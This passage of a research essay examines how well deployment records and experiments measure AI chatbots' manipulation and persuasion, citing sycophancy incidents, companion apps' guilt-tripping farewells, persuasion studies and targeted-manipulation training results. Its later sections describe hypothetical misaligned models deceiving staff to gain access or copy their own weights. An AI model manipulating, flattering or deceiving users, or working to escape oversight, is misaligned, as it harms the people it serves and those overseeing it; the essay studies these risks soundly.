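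OpenAI could add manipulation to the list, but a reliable count would be difficult. If attempts occur in one conversation per million, graders would need to read about three million to have a 95% chance of seeing even one. They would also have to recognize it, and a grader that judges only the final reply could miss an attempt spread over several replies that each seem innocent alone. The model's written reasoning makes it easier to judge what a reply was meant to do, but outsiders usually can't see it. When Sheahan and Carroll withheld this reasoning from their grader, its estimates became only slightly worse on average, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled. The same may be true of manipulation, since both depend on a difference between what the model has worked out and what it tells the user.

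Companies have made less precise statements. Dataconomy's *OpenAI research finds AI models can scheme and deliberately deceive users* (2025) quotes Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, as saying the company had not seen "consequential scheming" in its production traffic. By scheming he meant, roughly, a model secretly pursuing its own aims. He acknowledged smaller deceptions, such as ChatGPT claiming to have done a great job on a website when it hadn't. His remark is some evidence that serious attempts are rare, but he gave no rate and did not explain how thoroughly OpenAI had looked.

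Benchmarks produce rates for test conversations, not for ordinary use. The benchmark *DarkBench* checks for "dark patterns", a term first used for website designs that trick people into choices against their interests. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), about half of the *DarkBench* conversations with 14 models contained one. We can't turn that into an attempt rate for deployed models unless we know how closely the test conversations resemble what people ask chatbots.

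### A change in behavior within days

An OpenAI update in April 2025 showed how quickly a chatbot's behavior can change. OpenAI began releasing the update to GPT-4o, the model that most ChatGPT users then talked to, on 24 April and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update unintentionally made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million at the time.

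By Sunday, OpenAI's staff could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, which OpenAI says removed much of the problem. On Monday they began a rollback to the previous version that took about a day.

GPT-4o's ability to influence people is very unlikely to have risen and fallen on the same schedule. OpenAI published no measurements of that ability, so we are inferring this from the Sunday fix, which changed only the model's instructions and not its parameters. Someone who judged ability by observed behavior would have to conclude that ChatGPT became much better at pushing people towards rash decisions on Friday and lost most of that skill by Monday morning.

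The training rewards caused the behavior. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Nobody at the company seems to have wanted this result. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the behavior clearly contradicted the company's published specification for its models. A developer can therefore make a model more prone to harmful behavior without meaning to and without teaching it any new skill.

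OpenAI's pre-release checks had missed the problem. The new version did well on standard evaluations, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly "off", but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead with the release. As in Sharma and colleagues' data, users' approval was a poor guide to whether the chatbot was good for them.

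OpenAI did catch the change within about three days, but the behavior was easy to catch because it was common and fairly obvious. OpenAI probably wouldn't have noticed that weekend if the chatbot had subtly manipulated one user in a million.

Other shifts in behavior are harder to interpret. Anthropic changed the training data for relationship guidance and found that Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic in such conversations half as often as its predecessor, Opus 4.6. The two models may well differ in some abilities, but it would be strange to infer from this that Opus 4.7 is half as good at flattery. Sharma and colleagues found that disempowerment potential became more common in rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June. The rise roughly coincided with the release of new Claude models, but it was spread over months, during which the people who gave ratings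 may have changed or become more willing to confide in a chatbot. The GPT-4o episode is more informative because the users had little time to change.

The same model can behave very differently in different settings. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues tried to predict how often it would misbehave by having it write new replies to old conversations. For "calculator hacking", in which a model uses web search as a calculator, they predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies. After the release they found 35.2, about 21 times as many. They attribute the error mainly to differences between their simulated environment and the real one. Calculator hacking does little harm, but how often models attempt manipulation might depend just as much on the setting.

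### Apps that ask people not to leave

Some products seem to try to influence their users quite often. Companion apps offer a continuing friendship or romance with an AI character. Many earn money from advertising or subscriptions, so they gain when people stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six of these apps respond when a user says goodbye.

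They held 200 conversations with each app. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with the companion and then announced that it was leaving. Two people read each companion's reply and looked for six tactics, such as making the user feel guilty, hinting at something she would miss, or pretending to hold her back physically. The results varied a great deal:

| App | Share of farewells that met a manipulative reply |
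|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The first five averaged 37.4%. Most conversations don't include a farewell, since many people just stop typing. De Freitas and colleagues found one in 11.5% to 23.2% of the conversations in three real datasets. If users of companion apps say goodbye about as often, roughly 4% to 9% of their conversations would include one of these replies, or tens of thousands per million.

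Not all of these replies belong in our attempt rate, which covers only manipulation towards a harmful end. Keeping someone in a conversation for another minute does little harm, if any, although it may matter more to a lonely person who stays longer every night. Some of the characters may also have been playing a part. On three of the apps, the researchers chose popular characters at random, and a user who picks a possessive boyfriend might expect him to grab her arm.

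De Freitas and colleagues think the apps' commercial aims explain the pattern. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, produced no manipulative replies. That fits their explanation, but they saw only the apps' output, not the instructions or training behind it. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) notes that manipulative replies can also emerge from training without anyone designing them. Either way, the audit gives no reason to think Flourish's model couldn't write a guilt-inducing goodbye. By the rule of three, 200 replies without manipulation show only that it probably does so less than 1.5% of the time under these conditions.

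The tactics also work, at least briefly. In an experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, 1,161 adults each talked to a companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received a scripted reply. After a plain farewell, people sent an average of 0.23 more messages. When the companion said it had one more thing to tell them, they sent 3.60 and stayed for 98 seconds instead of 16. When it pleaded with them not to go because it existed only for them, they sent 0.93. People didn't report staying for enjoyment, and in a sample of those who wrote back, about three-quarters repeated that they were leaving.

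### Why much of the harm goes unrecorded

*Victims may not know.* In a further experiment, De Freitas and colleagues showed 1,137 adults one of these farewells from a fictional app and asked whether they would stop using it or warn other people about it. On a scale from 0 to 100, the intention to quit averaged 46 after a neutral goodbye, 74 after the companion refused to let the user leave, and 43 after it hinted that it had one more thing to say. People who saw the hint were also no more inclined to warn others than those who saw the neutral goodbye. Participants were only imagining the situation, so we shouldn't rely too much on the exact figures. Still, the hint had kept people longest and was the tactic least likely to lead to a complaint. The recording rate, *d*, may therefore be lowest for the tactics that work best.

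Sharma and colleagues found something similar in real conversations. Most users who showed signs of actualized reality distortion went on believing what Claude had confirmed, and some thanked it. These users have no reason to complain, so a company that looked for harm among its thumbs-down ratings would miss them.

*AI Watchdog* found that people who recognize a manipulative design still report being influenced by it. So when a transcript shows a user objecting to the chatbot's tactics, a reviewer may wrongly record the manipulation as a failed attempt.

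*Users often express regret outside the conversation.* Opus could find regret only if the user expressed it in the same conversation. Someone who follows bad advice and later regrets it may tell a friend or nobody. After the first farewell experiment, one participant posted a screenshot of the companion's reply on Reddit, where other people described similar replies as clingy and possessive. A company that searched only its own chat logs would have missed that post and the responses to it.

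The harmed person may not be the user. In some of the conversations that Sharma and colleagues describe, Claude wrote romantic messages for users and suggested psychological tactics to go with them. If those messages manipulated anyone, they manipulated the recipients, who took no part in the conversation and may not have known that a chatbot was involved.

A reviewer who reads a single transcript can miss slow influence. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analyzes the chat histories of 19 people who say that chatbots harmed them psychologically. The histories contain 391,562 messages, an average of more than 20,000 per person. The users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages, and the chatbots falsely presented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of theirs. If a belief grows over months, there may be nothing in any one conversation that a reviewer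 would call severe. OpenAI's graders, who label only the last reply, would see even less of the change.

*Privacy limits what researchers can link together.* Sharma and colleagues write that privacy restrictions confined them to single transcripts, and they used automated summaries so that nobody had to read the conversations. Anthropic also keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time. Williams and colleagues left out users who hadn't allowed OpenAI to use their data for improving its models. They also left out all "Temporary Chats", where people perhaps discuss what they most want to keep private. These protections are valuable, and a company can't drop them just to get a better estimate of *d*.

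Researchers outside the companies have to work with public data. Sheahan and Carroll tested *WildChat*, a collection of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to publication. They had recent OpenAI models write new final replies to a sample of these conversations. The rates of misbehavior were typically within a factor of three or four of the real ones, which is impressive for such old data. But about two-thirds of the sampled conversations contained no more than two user messages, so they left little room for gradual influence.

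For reasons like these, Sharma and colleagues say their rates of actualized harm are probably a lower bound. This seems right if their classifier produced few false positives. They don't estimate how much higher the true rates might be, and nobody else seems to have measured *d* for chatbot manipulation.

### Harm that the chatbot did not cause

Records can also overstate the harm a chatbot caused. Someone who becomes delusional during months of heavy chatbot use may already have been falling ill, and may have used the chatbot so heavily because of the illness. Lawsuits over delusions or suicides linked to chatbots face this difficulty. De Freitas and colleagues mention legal disputes involving Character.ai and Chai. In such a lawsuit, the family may have a log in which the chatbot encouraged a dangerous belief, while the company may have evidence that the belief came first. Both pieces of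 evidence may be accurate, since a chatbot can worsen an illness it didn't start.

Chatbots have so many users that some tragedies will follow their use by coincidence. Vaswani's *OpenAI Data Shows 560,000 ChatGPT Users Flag Signs of Psychosis Every Week* reports an OpenAI estimate from October 2025 that about 0.07% of weekly users, or about 560,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Suppose ChatGPT had caused none of these crises, but the families of one in 10,000 of these people blamed it. There would be 56 mistaken complaints, many with disturbing transcripts attached.

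The 19 chat histories can't establish whether chatbots' claims to be sentient explain the users' delusions. The researchers chose participants because harm had been reported. Many came from a support group for people who felt that chatbots had harmed them, and others had appeared in news stories. The researchers had no matching group of equally heavy users who stayed well. If chatbots claimed to be sentient just as often with those users, the claims would be a less plausible explanation of the delusions.

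*DelusionEval* (2026) holds the user's side fixed by taking 589 conversation histories from 18 people who reported delusional spirals and comparing current chatbots' replies with the original chatbot's. The current chatbots still show behaviors linked to such spirals. This is good evidence about what chatbots are inclined to do in a conversation that has already gone wrong. It can't show whether the people would have recovered if the chatbot had answered differently, because they never saw the new replies.

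Even a chatbot that caused the harm may not have tried to manipulate anyone, since it may just have agreed with everything a vulnerable person said. A court could hold the company responsible for the result without deciding what the chatbot was trying to do.

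## How much influence grows when a model is told or trained to persuade

Deployment records mostly show chatbots that nobody has asked to influence anyone. Researchers can test how much more influence a chatbot could have by starting with the same model and changing its instructions or training. If its influence then rises sharply, its everyday behavior was a poor guide to how well it could persuade.

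Ordinary replies have some influence. According to Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026), the summaries popular chatbots give in answer to simple history questions can shift people's social and political opinions, although nobody meant them to. Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, asked 336 people whether to change US defense spending. People whose chatbot framed the subject around particular values chose differently from those given a neutral chatbot.

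A chatbot seems to have far more influence when it promotes products than when it only displays them. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), people chose a sponsored book 27% of the time in one condition and 61% of the time in another, compared with the 20% expected if they chose at random. Judging by the study's labels for these conditions, the chatbot only displayed the sponsored books in the first and promoted them in the second. If that reading is right, someone who had watched only the first chatbot would have badly underestimated how much a chatbot can influence people when it promotes books.

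### Gemini 3 Pro with a goal and with manipulative instructions

Akbulut and colleagues studied manipulation more directly, in nine studies of Google's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people. The studies covered public policy, finance and health in each of the UK, the US and India. Participants first gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100. One policy question was whether police should use live facial recognition in public places. In the finance studies, participants divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, and in the health studies they chose between two invented food supplements.

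About a third of the participants then read cards with one-sided arguments. The others exchanged at least five messages each way with Gemini, which had a hidden goal of moving them towards one answer. For half of this group, the researchers also told Gemini to use manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt. For the other half, they gave it the goal but told it not to invent facts or deceive anyone.

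The instructions changed Gemini's behavior greatly. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of its replies contained a manipulative cue when the researchers asked for such cues, compared with 8.8% when they gave it only the goal. An automated grader counted the cues, and the researchers validated it only on policy. The effect on people was less clear. In the table, participants "switched" if they crossed the midpoint of the scale towards Gemini's goal or the cards' position. Their views "hardened" if they started neutral or already leaned towards that side, and then moved at least half of the remaining distance to that end of the scale.

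| Outcome | Cards | Gemini, goal only | Gemini, goal and cues | Reliable difference between the two Gemini groups? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: switched | 31% | 46% | 49% | No |
| Policy: hardened | 47% | 55% | 56% | No |
| Finance: switched | 35% | 62% | 65% | No |
| Finance: hardened | 17% | 42% | 49% | Yes |
| Health: switched | 46% | 41% | 55% | Yes |
| Health: hardened | 58% | 50% | 59% | Yes |

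The researchers also measured six actions, such as signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus to try a supplement. None of these differed reliably between the two Gemini groups. So the instruction to use manipulative cues reliably changed three of the twelve outcomes.

In the health studies, Gemini hardened fewer people's preferences than the cards did when it was given only a goal. When its instructions also told it to use manipulative cues, the share of people it got to switch rose from 41% to 55%. An evaluator who had tested only the first version might have concluded that Gemini could hardly influence anyone's choice of supplement. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that Gemini's built-in safeguards on health may have made it less engaging by keeping it close to the information supplied. Participants did find it more repetitive and less helpful on health than on the other subjects. If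 the safeguards are the explanation, the poor result reflected how Gemini was inclined to behave, and it was able to influence people more than that result showed.

These figures also give a rough idea of *s*, the success rate of attempts. On policy, Gemini made about 14 to 18 more people in a hundred switch than the cards did. On finance, it made about 27 to 30 more switch, and on health the difference ranged from about 6 fewer to 9 more. The finance studies could therefore support a company's assumption that *s* is at least 20%, but the health studies could not. Even the finance figures include people whom Gemini persuaded with good arguments, which is why Akbulut and colleagues call this measure "persuasive efficacy" rather than manipulative efficacy. Results also differed by country, with reliable differences in 22 of 24 comparisons between India and either the UK or the US.

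### Why similar results do not show full effort

Gemini gave more than three times as many manipulative replies when instructed to, but it did no better on most outcomes. One could object that instructing a model to manipulate may therefore add little to its influence, and that its ordinary behavior may already show nearly everything it can do. If so, deployment records would be good evidence about capability after all.

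But in both groups Gemini had a persuasive goal, which a chatbot in ordinary use usually lacks. The researchers varied only how it was to pursue that goal. To measure the goal's effect, we need a group in which Gemini has none.

Akbulut and colleagues tested Gemini with simulated users, which were language models playing the part of participants. When they told Gemini to help the user reach a decision, 1.9% of its replies contained a manipulative cue. With a persuasive goal the figure was 22.3%, about twelve times as high, and with instructions to use cues it was 64.5%. The test measured how often Gemini used the cues but not whether they would have worked on real people, because all the users were simulated.

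Counting cues doesn't measure effort either. A model could work very hard to change someone's mind by choosing exactly the right facts and still score zero. Some of the cues may also be bad tactics. People were less likely to change their beliefs in conversations where Gemini appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it maligned some group or cast doubt on the people and institutions around them. These are only correlations, and Gemini may have turned to fear when it was already failing. Still, a salesman ordered to frighten every customer may sell less than one who chooses his own approach, but that wouldn't show that the second salesman was doing his best.

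The lack of a reliable difference also doesn't rule out a benefit from the added instructions. On policy, 49% of people switched when Gemini was told to use cues and 46% when it was given only a goal. With about 500 people in each group, the true effect of the instructions could be anything from a loss of about 2 percentage points to a gain of nearly 10. Gemini did better with the instructions on eleven of the twelve outcomes and practically the same on the other. The outcomes aren't all independent, since several come from the same people, but they lean towards a modest benefit.

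### Prompts and training designed to persuade

To learn how well models can persuade at full effort, researchers have to look for whatever works best, not just whatever looks most manipulative. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) did this in three experiments. The researchers had 76,977 British adults each discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared their final ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

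The simplest prompt, which told a model only to be as persuasive as it could, moved people 8.34 points on average. A prompt that told the model to focus on facts and evidence moved them 10.60 points, or 27% more. Some prompts based on well-known theories of persuasion did worse than the simple one, including one that told the model to connect the issue to the listener's moral values. Instructions that seem to demand more skill can therefore make a model look less persuasive than it could be, and an evaluator who tries only one or two prompts may pick a bad one.

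The researchers also tried two kinds of persuasion training. First, they trained a model further on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations so far to get it to imitate them, but this had no reliable effect. Second, they trained a separate "reward model" on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each possible reply would change a person's mind. The chatbot then drafted at least twelve replies at every turn, and the system sent the one that the reward model rated highest.

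Choosing replies in this way added 2.32 points for two open models from Meta's Llama family. The smaller one rose from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as OpenAI's August 2024 version of GPT-4o. An evaluator who tested the small model without the reward model would have missed about a third of its potential influence. For the most advanced commercial models, the same method added only 0.63 points on average. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models' draft replies may have been too similar for the choice between them to matter much.

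Developers' own training made a larger difference. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was about 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, though the two were thought to be the same size. This complicates Harding and Sharadin's view that the training that turns a model into a chatbot mostly changes what it tries to do, not how well it does it, because both versions were told to persuade. The newer version may have learned something new, or it may just have used more of what it already knew in each conversation. Either way, a company can't assume that the results of a persuasion test still hold after it updates the model.

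The researchers then looked for the best combination of model, prompt and training. They used part of their data to predict which 500 conversations would be most persuasive. These conversations moved people 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 points in the average condition. They moved people who had initially disagreed with the statement 26.5 points.

These results also suggest how far a model can fall short of its full-effort success rate, *k*. If points on the scale roughly stand in for success, the simple prompt had 79% of the effect of the best prompt, and the average condition had 59% of the effect of the best combination. Both figures probably overstate the fraction that a deployed chatbot achieves, because the comparison is only with the best that the researchers tried. Even the simple prompt also told the model to do its utmost, unlike an ordinary request for help with a tax form.

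#### The cost in accuracy

The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less truthful. Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 factual claims with an automated system, whose ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81% of the claims were more accurate than not. But for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the share fell from 78% to 62% when the prompt asked for facts and evidence. In the 500 most persuasive conversations, nearly 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

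The evidence is mostly against the idea that false claims made the models persuasive. When the researchers told the larger Llama model to make things up, it made slightly more false claims but didn't become more persuasive. Models were persuasive when they made a lot of claims, which is also when more of their claims were wrong.

Google DeepMind defines manipulation as deliberate, so if a chatbot gives someone twenty facts and six are false through carelessness, it's hard to say whether it has manipulated them. These experiments measure a model's ability to change minds, which it could use honestly or dishonestly, and don't measure manipulation separately. But the invented facts worked about as well as the others, so a model that set out to mislead people wouldn't obviously be at a disadvantage.

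### Against debate champions and fundraisers

One way to judge whether a shift of ten or fifteen points is large is to see how far skilled people can move the same audience. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had 6,923 people hold text conversations with either an AI model or a human persuader, without telling them which. The three experiments on opinions used ten British policy questions, and the researchers instructed the models to concentrate on information.

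The human persuaders were skilled and had strong reasons to try hard. One group was the best 87 performers from a tournament that started with 1,154 people. Another was 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the questions they expected to argue best, spent about eight paid hours on research, and could win up to £1,000 as well as a bonus for each conversation.

| Human persuaders | Average shift they achieved, in points | AI's advantage over them, in points |
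|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

For the coaching, 43 of the debaters returned and practiced against the AI that had beaten them. They could read its instructions and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations, but they narrowed the gap only a little. The researchers also estimated each human persuader's effect separately, and none of the 318 estimates was higher than the AI's average.

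The AI lost its advantage over the coached debaters when the researchers limited it to roughly the debaters' pace and message length. Without the limit, it wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. With the limit, its effect fell by 4.2 points. It still had the same goal and the same instructions to use information, but it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37.

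The same models therefore appeared either to match the best debaters or to clearly outperform them, depending on how much they could write. A company that saw its chatbot only in short exchanges might similarly underestimate how persuasive it could be, even if the chatbot was trying to persuade people in every exchange.

In the fourth experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 and eighteen canvassers tried to get people to donate some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a conversation about something unrelated, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude raised it by 21.3 pence. Unlike in the earlier experiments, the researchers told Claude to describe what each donation would achieve. Earlier work had found that conversations packed with information are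 very good at changing opinions but less good at getting people to take political action. An evaluator who used the best prompt for changing opinions might therefore underestimate how well a model can get people to act.

People were also bad at noticing when a persuader made false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with how strongly people felt that the persuader had lied or made things up. This is another reason to expect that skilled manipulation is rarely recorded when it happens.

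### Signs of levelling off

A skeptic might accept all this and still argue that people will only change their minds so far, however clever the chatbot, and that today's models may already be near that limit. Some evidence supports this.

In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model was associated with a gain in persuasiveness of about 1.6 points. Each further gain of that size needs another tenfold increase, so two extra points would take roughly eighteen times the computing power. Among models that large companies had trained into chatbots, they found no reliable connection between size and persuasiveness. GPT-4.5 and Grok-3 were both less persuasive than the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, which was thought to be much smaller.

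Extra information may also have less effect when there is already a lot of it. In the 2025 experiments, each additional claim was associated with a gain of about 0.30 points in persuasion. In the 2026 experiments, the AI made about 25 more claims and was 4.2 points more persuasive without the limit on its writing, a gain of about 0.17 points per claim. The comparison is rough because the limit also made the AI slower and the two studies used different models and questions. Personal information about the listener added less than half a point on average in the 2025 experiments.

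However, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models from late 2025 were more persuasive than real campaign advertisements, whereas earlier work had found no detectable difference in persuasiveness between older models and the advertisements. Training may also still be making models more persuasive, even though persuasiveness is only weakly connected with size. The two versions of GPT-4o differed in persuasiveness by more than the gain expected from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

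Even if persuasion has levelled off, that wouldn't help an inability argument much, because these models would have levelled off somewhere above world-champion debaters. The experiments also measured opinions about policy after one conversation, which gives us little reason to expect the same limit when a chatbot spends months persuading a lonely person to trust it with her savings.

### What experimenters can't test

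An experiment gives a lower bound on a model's ability at the task it tests. The experiments above probably underestimate the model's full ability by a wide margin in some respects, and in others they tested a different task from the one that matters.

The stakes were low, since participants could only give away a £1 bonus or divide imaginary money between fictional funds. People may part with a pound much more easily than with their savings, so the share who would make a ruinous real investment could be lower than the 65% who switched funds. It could also be higher, because Gemini had less time and information than a patient swindler would want.

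Time may be the most important difference. In the 2026 experiments on opinions, a typical persuasive conversation lasted 14 minutes, and none could go beyond ten exchanges. The 19 people in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* averaged more than 20,000 messages. The effect of a single conversation fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and its effect on donations was no longer detectable. Nobody knows whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect or increase it. The small benefit of personal information in the 2025 experiments may also be a poor guide to longer use, because those models had only some demographic details and a participant's stated reasons for her view, not what a person confides over months.

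The participants were paid adult volunteers in online studies. They may have read more carefully than most people would, which would have helped a chatbot that relies on long, factual messages. Outside a study, many people would close the window. But the researchers didn't seek out the people who are easiest to manipulate. Akbulut and colleagues leave techniques that exploit vulnerable people to future research, along with companionship, romance and mental health, where the harm could be among the worst.

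The studies also didn't test models at their most persuasive. Neither Akbulut and colleagues nor the 2026 experiments used models trained specifically to persuade. The 2025 experiments did, but the reward model could choose only among replies written under the same prompt. Hackenburg and colleagues expect it would have done better if it could choose freely between strategies, and they describe their result as a likely lower bound.

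Researchers could run longer conversations and use stronger models. Testing for serious harm would be much harder, because they would have to try to cause it. Akbulut and colleagues say it would be indefensible to cause participants real harm, so they invented the funds, supplements and charities, and afterwards had every participant watch an explanation and pass a quiz about it. They gave Gemini its most aggressive instructions only when it was talking to simulated users.

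Other precautions limit what outsiders can learn. The UK AI Security Institute, which supported the 2026 experiments, doesn't allow the researchers to share most of the conversations because they contain personal information and someone could use them to train a more persuasive model. Google DeepMind, which has an exploratory risk threshold for harmful manipulation, wants to study conversations about deeply held personal beliefs, where King says users might be more susceptible. The company is still working out how to do that ethically.

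## Why ordinary conversations do not represent the situations that matter

Success rates from deployment records are averages over everyone who uses a chatbot, but some harms require manipulating only a few people. To steal an advanced AI model from the company that built it, for example, a manipulator might need the help of only one employee with the right access, on one occasion. A success rate measured on the general public is weak evidence of how that employee would respond.

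### Averages and chosen targets

Suppose 100,000 people use a model. Ten of them are engineers who have worked with it every day for a year and can give it access to protected systems. If the model tried to manipulate every user, it would succeed with 60% of the engineers and 0.1% of everyone else. A researcher who had it try once on each user would count about 106 successes, or about 0.1% of users. If the engineers were as hard to manipulate as everyone else, she would count about 100. Counts of that size typically vary by about ten by chance, so she couldn't tell the two cases apart. Yet a model that approached only the engineers would have an 84% chance of at least one success in two independent attempts.

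Researchers can look for such differences by reporting results separately for each group, as Akbulut and colleagues did for countries and subject areas. But they can only report on groups they recruited, and volunteers for online studies rarely include engineers with access to a model's files.

A low success rate can also be dangerous if the manipulator can keep trying. At 1% per person, a model that tried 100 employees would succeed with at least one of them 63% of the time. However, a failed attempt may expose the model. If employees who resist report one attempt in ten, and the company shuts the model down at the first report, its chance of succeeding before that falls to about 9%. If they report half, it falls to 2%. With the ten engineers, the model would still succeed 75% of the time even if half of its failures were reported, so a few receptive people can matter more than many resistant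 ones.

### How models learn to pick their targets

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed that a model can learn to single out receptive people even when nobody intends it to. The researchers had a small Llama model from Meta talk to simulated users, trained it on the users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and repeated the cycle. In one setting, the model acted as a therapist for people tempted by drugs, violence or theft. Most users gave good ratings for sound advice. A minority, whom the background notes typically described as gullible or too dependent on the therapist, gave good ratings when it encouraged them to give in. Even when this minority made up only 2% of users, the model learned to encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

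When 2% of users were receptive, the trained model scored no differently from the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language. Adding ordinary safety training improved scores on these tests but did little to reduce the harmful behavior. In another setting, the model learned to tell users falsely that their bookings had gone through. When the researchers filtered harmful conversations out of the training data, it stopped lying and instead talked users out of making the booking.

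All of these users were simulated, so the experiments show what the model attempted but not whether real people would have followed its advice. The model is also old now and was small for its time.

Later work suggests that targeting depends on what information a model has about each user. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, trained another small model with simulated users, some of whom privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They tested it on 1,000 Reddit posts by people asking whether they were to blame for a dispute. When the users' wishes had been hidden during training, the model became more likely to take any poster's side. For every 10-percentage-point increase in the share of simulated users seeking validation, the share of at-fault posters it cleared rose by 3 to 4 percentage points. Asking the model to be honest made almost no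 difference.

When users' wishes were visible during training, the model mostly targeted the people who wanted validation. It took their side at least 96% of the time, whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter with the others. When the wishes were hidden, the model's behavior shifted for everyone. Standard benchmarks didn't detect that shift either, but a company that reviewed ordinary conversations would be more likely to notice it than the targeted behavior. An assistant that has read a colleague's messages for a year can tell a lot about what she wants, so its behavior may be closer to the targeted kind.

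Models can also target people without being specially trained to do so. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) had 15 models play customer-service assistants and gave each a hidden instruction to promote the option it would not normally recommend. In one example, a customer short of money asked an airline's assistant whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. The model recommended the refund all 20 times without the instruction, but with it, the model recommended the voucher and cited her lack of money as the reason.

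The nine open models pushed the hidden option in 13.9% of their replies without the instruction and 54.1% with it. Twelve of the 15 models used a customer's statement of distress or money trouble to support the push more than they used a matched customer's statement of being calm or well off. But GPT-6.1-sol pushed the hidden option in at most 2.1% of its replies, so models don't always follow such instructions. Jiang and colleagues studied single replies to invented customers and didn't measure whether the pushes would work.

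### A model inside the company that built it

Dassanayake and colleagues imagine a *misaligned* model inside the company, one that pursues a goal contrary to what its developers or users want. Its goal might be to copy its own weights, the numbers that define the model, to a server outside the company. Getting an employee to help might be easier than breaking through the company's technical security.

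A model with a reason to manipulate people, which a public chatbot answering a tax question usually lacks, could try to do so much more often. If it also had months to work in, it could make fuller use of its ability. In one example, a model assists safety researchers and earns their trust through useful contributions. It then asks for wider access, supposedly to speed up the research. When they hesitate, it reminds them of its good record and warns that every day of delay could mean preventable suffering. By then it would also know a good deal about each researcher's motives and worries, and could approach whoever seemed most likely to agree.

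Some users of public chatbots also have long relationships with them and confide in them. But these users can't hand over a company's model weights, and manipulating one of them wouldn't have the same consequences. So even an accurate record of how often public chatbots manipulate people would leave out the people who matter most in this scenario.

In 2025, Dassanayake and colleagues thought that models probably couldn't yet carry out advanced attacks of this kind, but expected such attacks to succeed within a few years unless companies prepared for them. Their assessment of 2025 models is now several model generations old, and it was partly a guess even then. They noted that researchers had tested manipulation in simple settings, but not in scenarios where a model uses it to disable oversight or steal its own weights.

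### Earned trust and high-stakes requests

A forum essay, *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, argues that a salesman is the wrong picture of AI persuasion. Its example is a hypothetical politician whose AI adviser is nearly always right. He once ignored its warning about an infrastructure bill, and his state had to spend $40 million on emergency repairs. Later the AI tells him, falsely, that his longtime human adviser is undermining him. He has no special reason to doubt this, since the AI says it in the same helpful tone as its true advice. When he asks for evidence against the claim, the AI gives him only the weakest. He would have to be on guard all the time to protect himself from an AI that needs to deceive him only occasionally.

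If this is right, a long record of honest help is poor evidence that a model couldn't deceive the staff who work with it, because that record is part of the reason they would believe the model.

A skeptic can reply that people stubbornly resist claims they have strong reasons to reject, and are cautious about requests that could get them fired. An engineer who takes a model's coding advice all day may still balk when it asks her to send secret files to an unknown server. One commenter on the essay compared AI advisers to human technical advisers, who often exaggerate the threats in their own field. Politicians listen to them, but the commenter wouldn't call them "extremely persuasive". The commenter was more worried about a future where events move so fast that leaders have to defer to their advisers on nearly everything. The essay's author replied that an AI adviser would also select and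 summarize much of what a leader reads, so it might not need to be especially good at persuasion.

The skeptic is probably right that blunt requests would succeed less often when the stakes are high. We don't know how much less often, because participants in the persuasion experiments had at most about a pound to lose. But a model could instead ask for several small favors that each seem routine, and these may be harder to resist because they don't look high-stakes.

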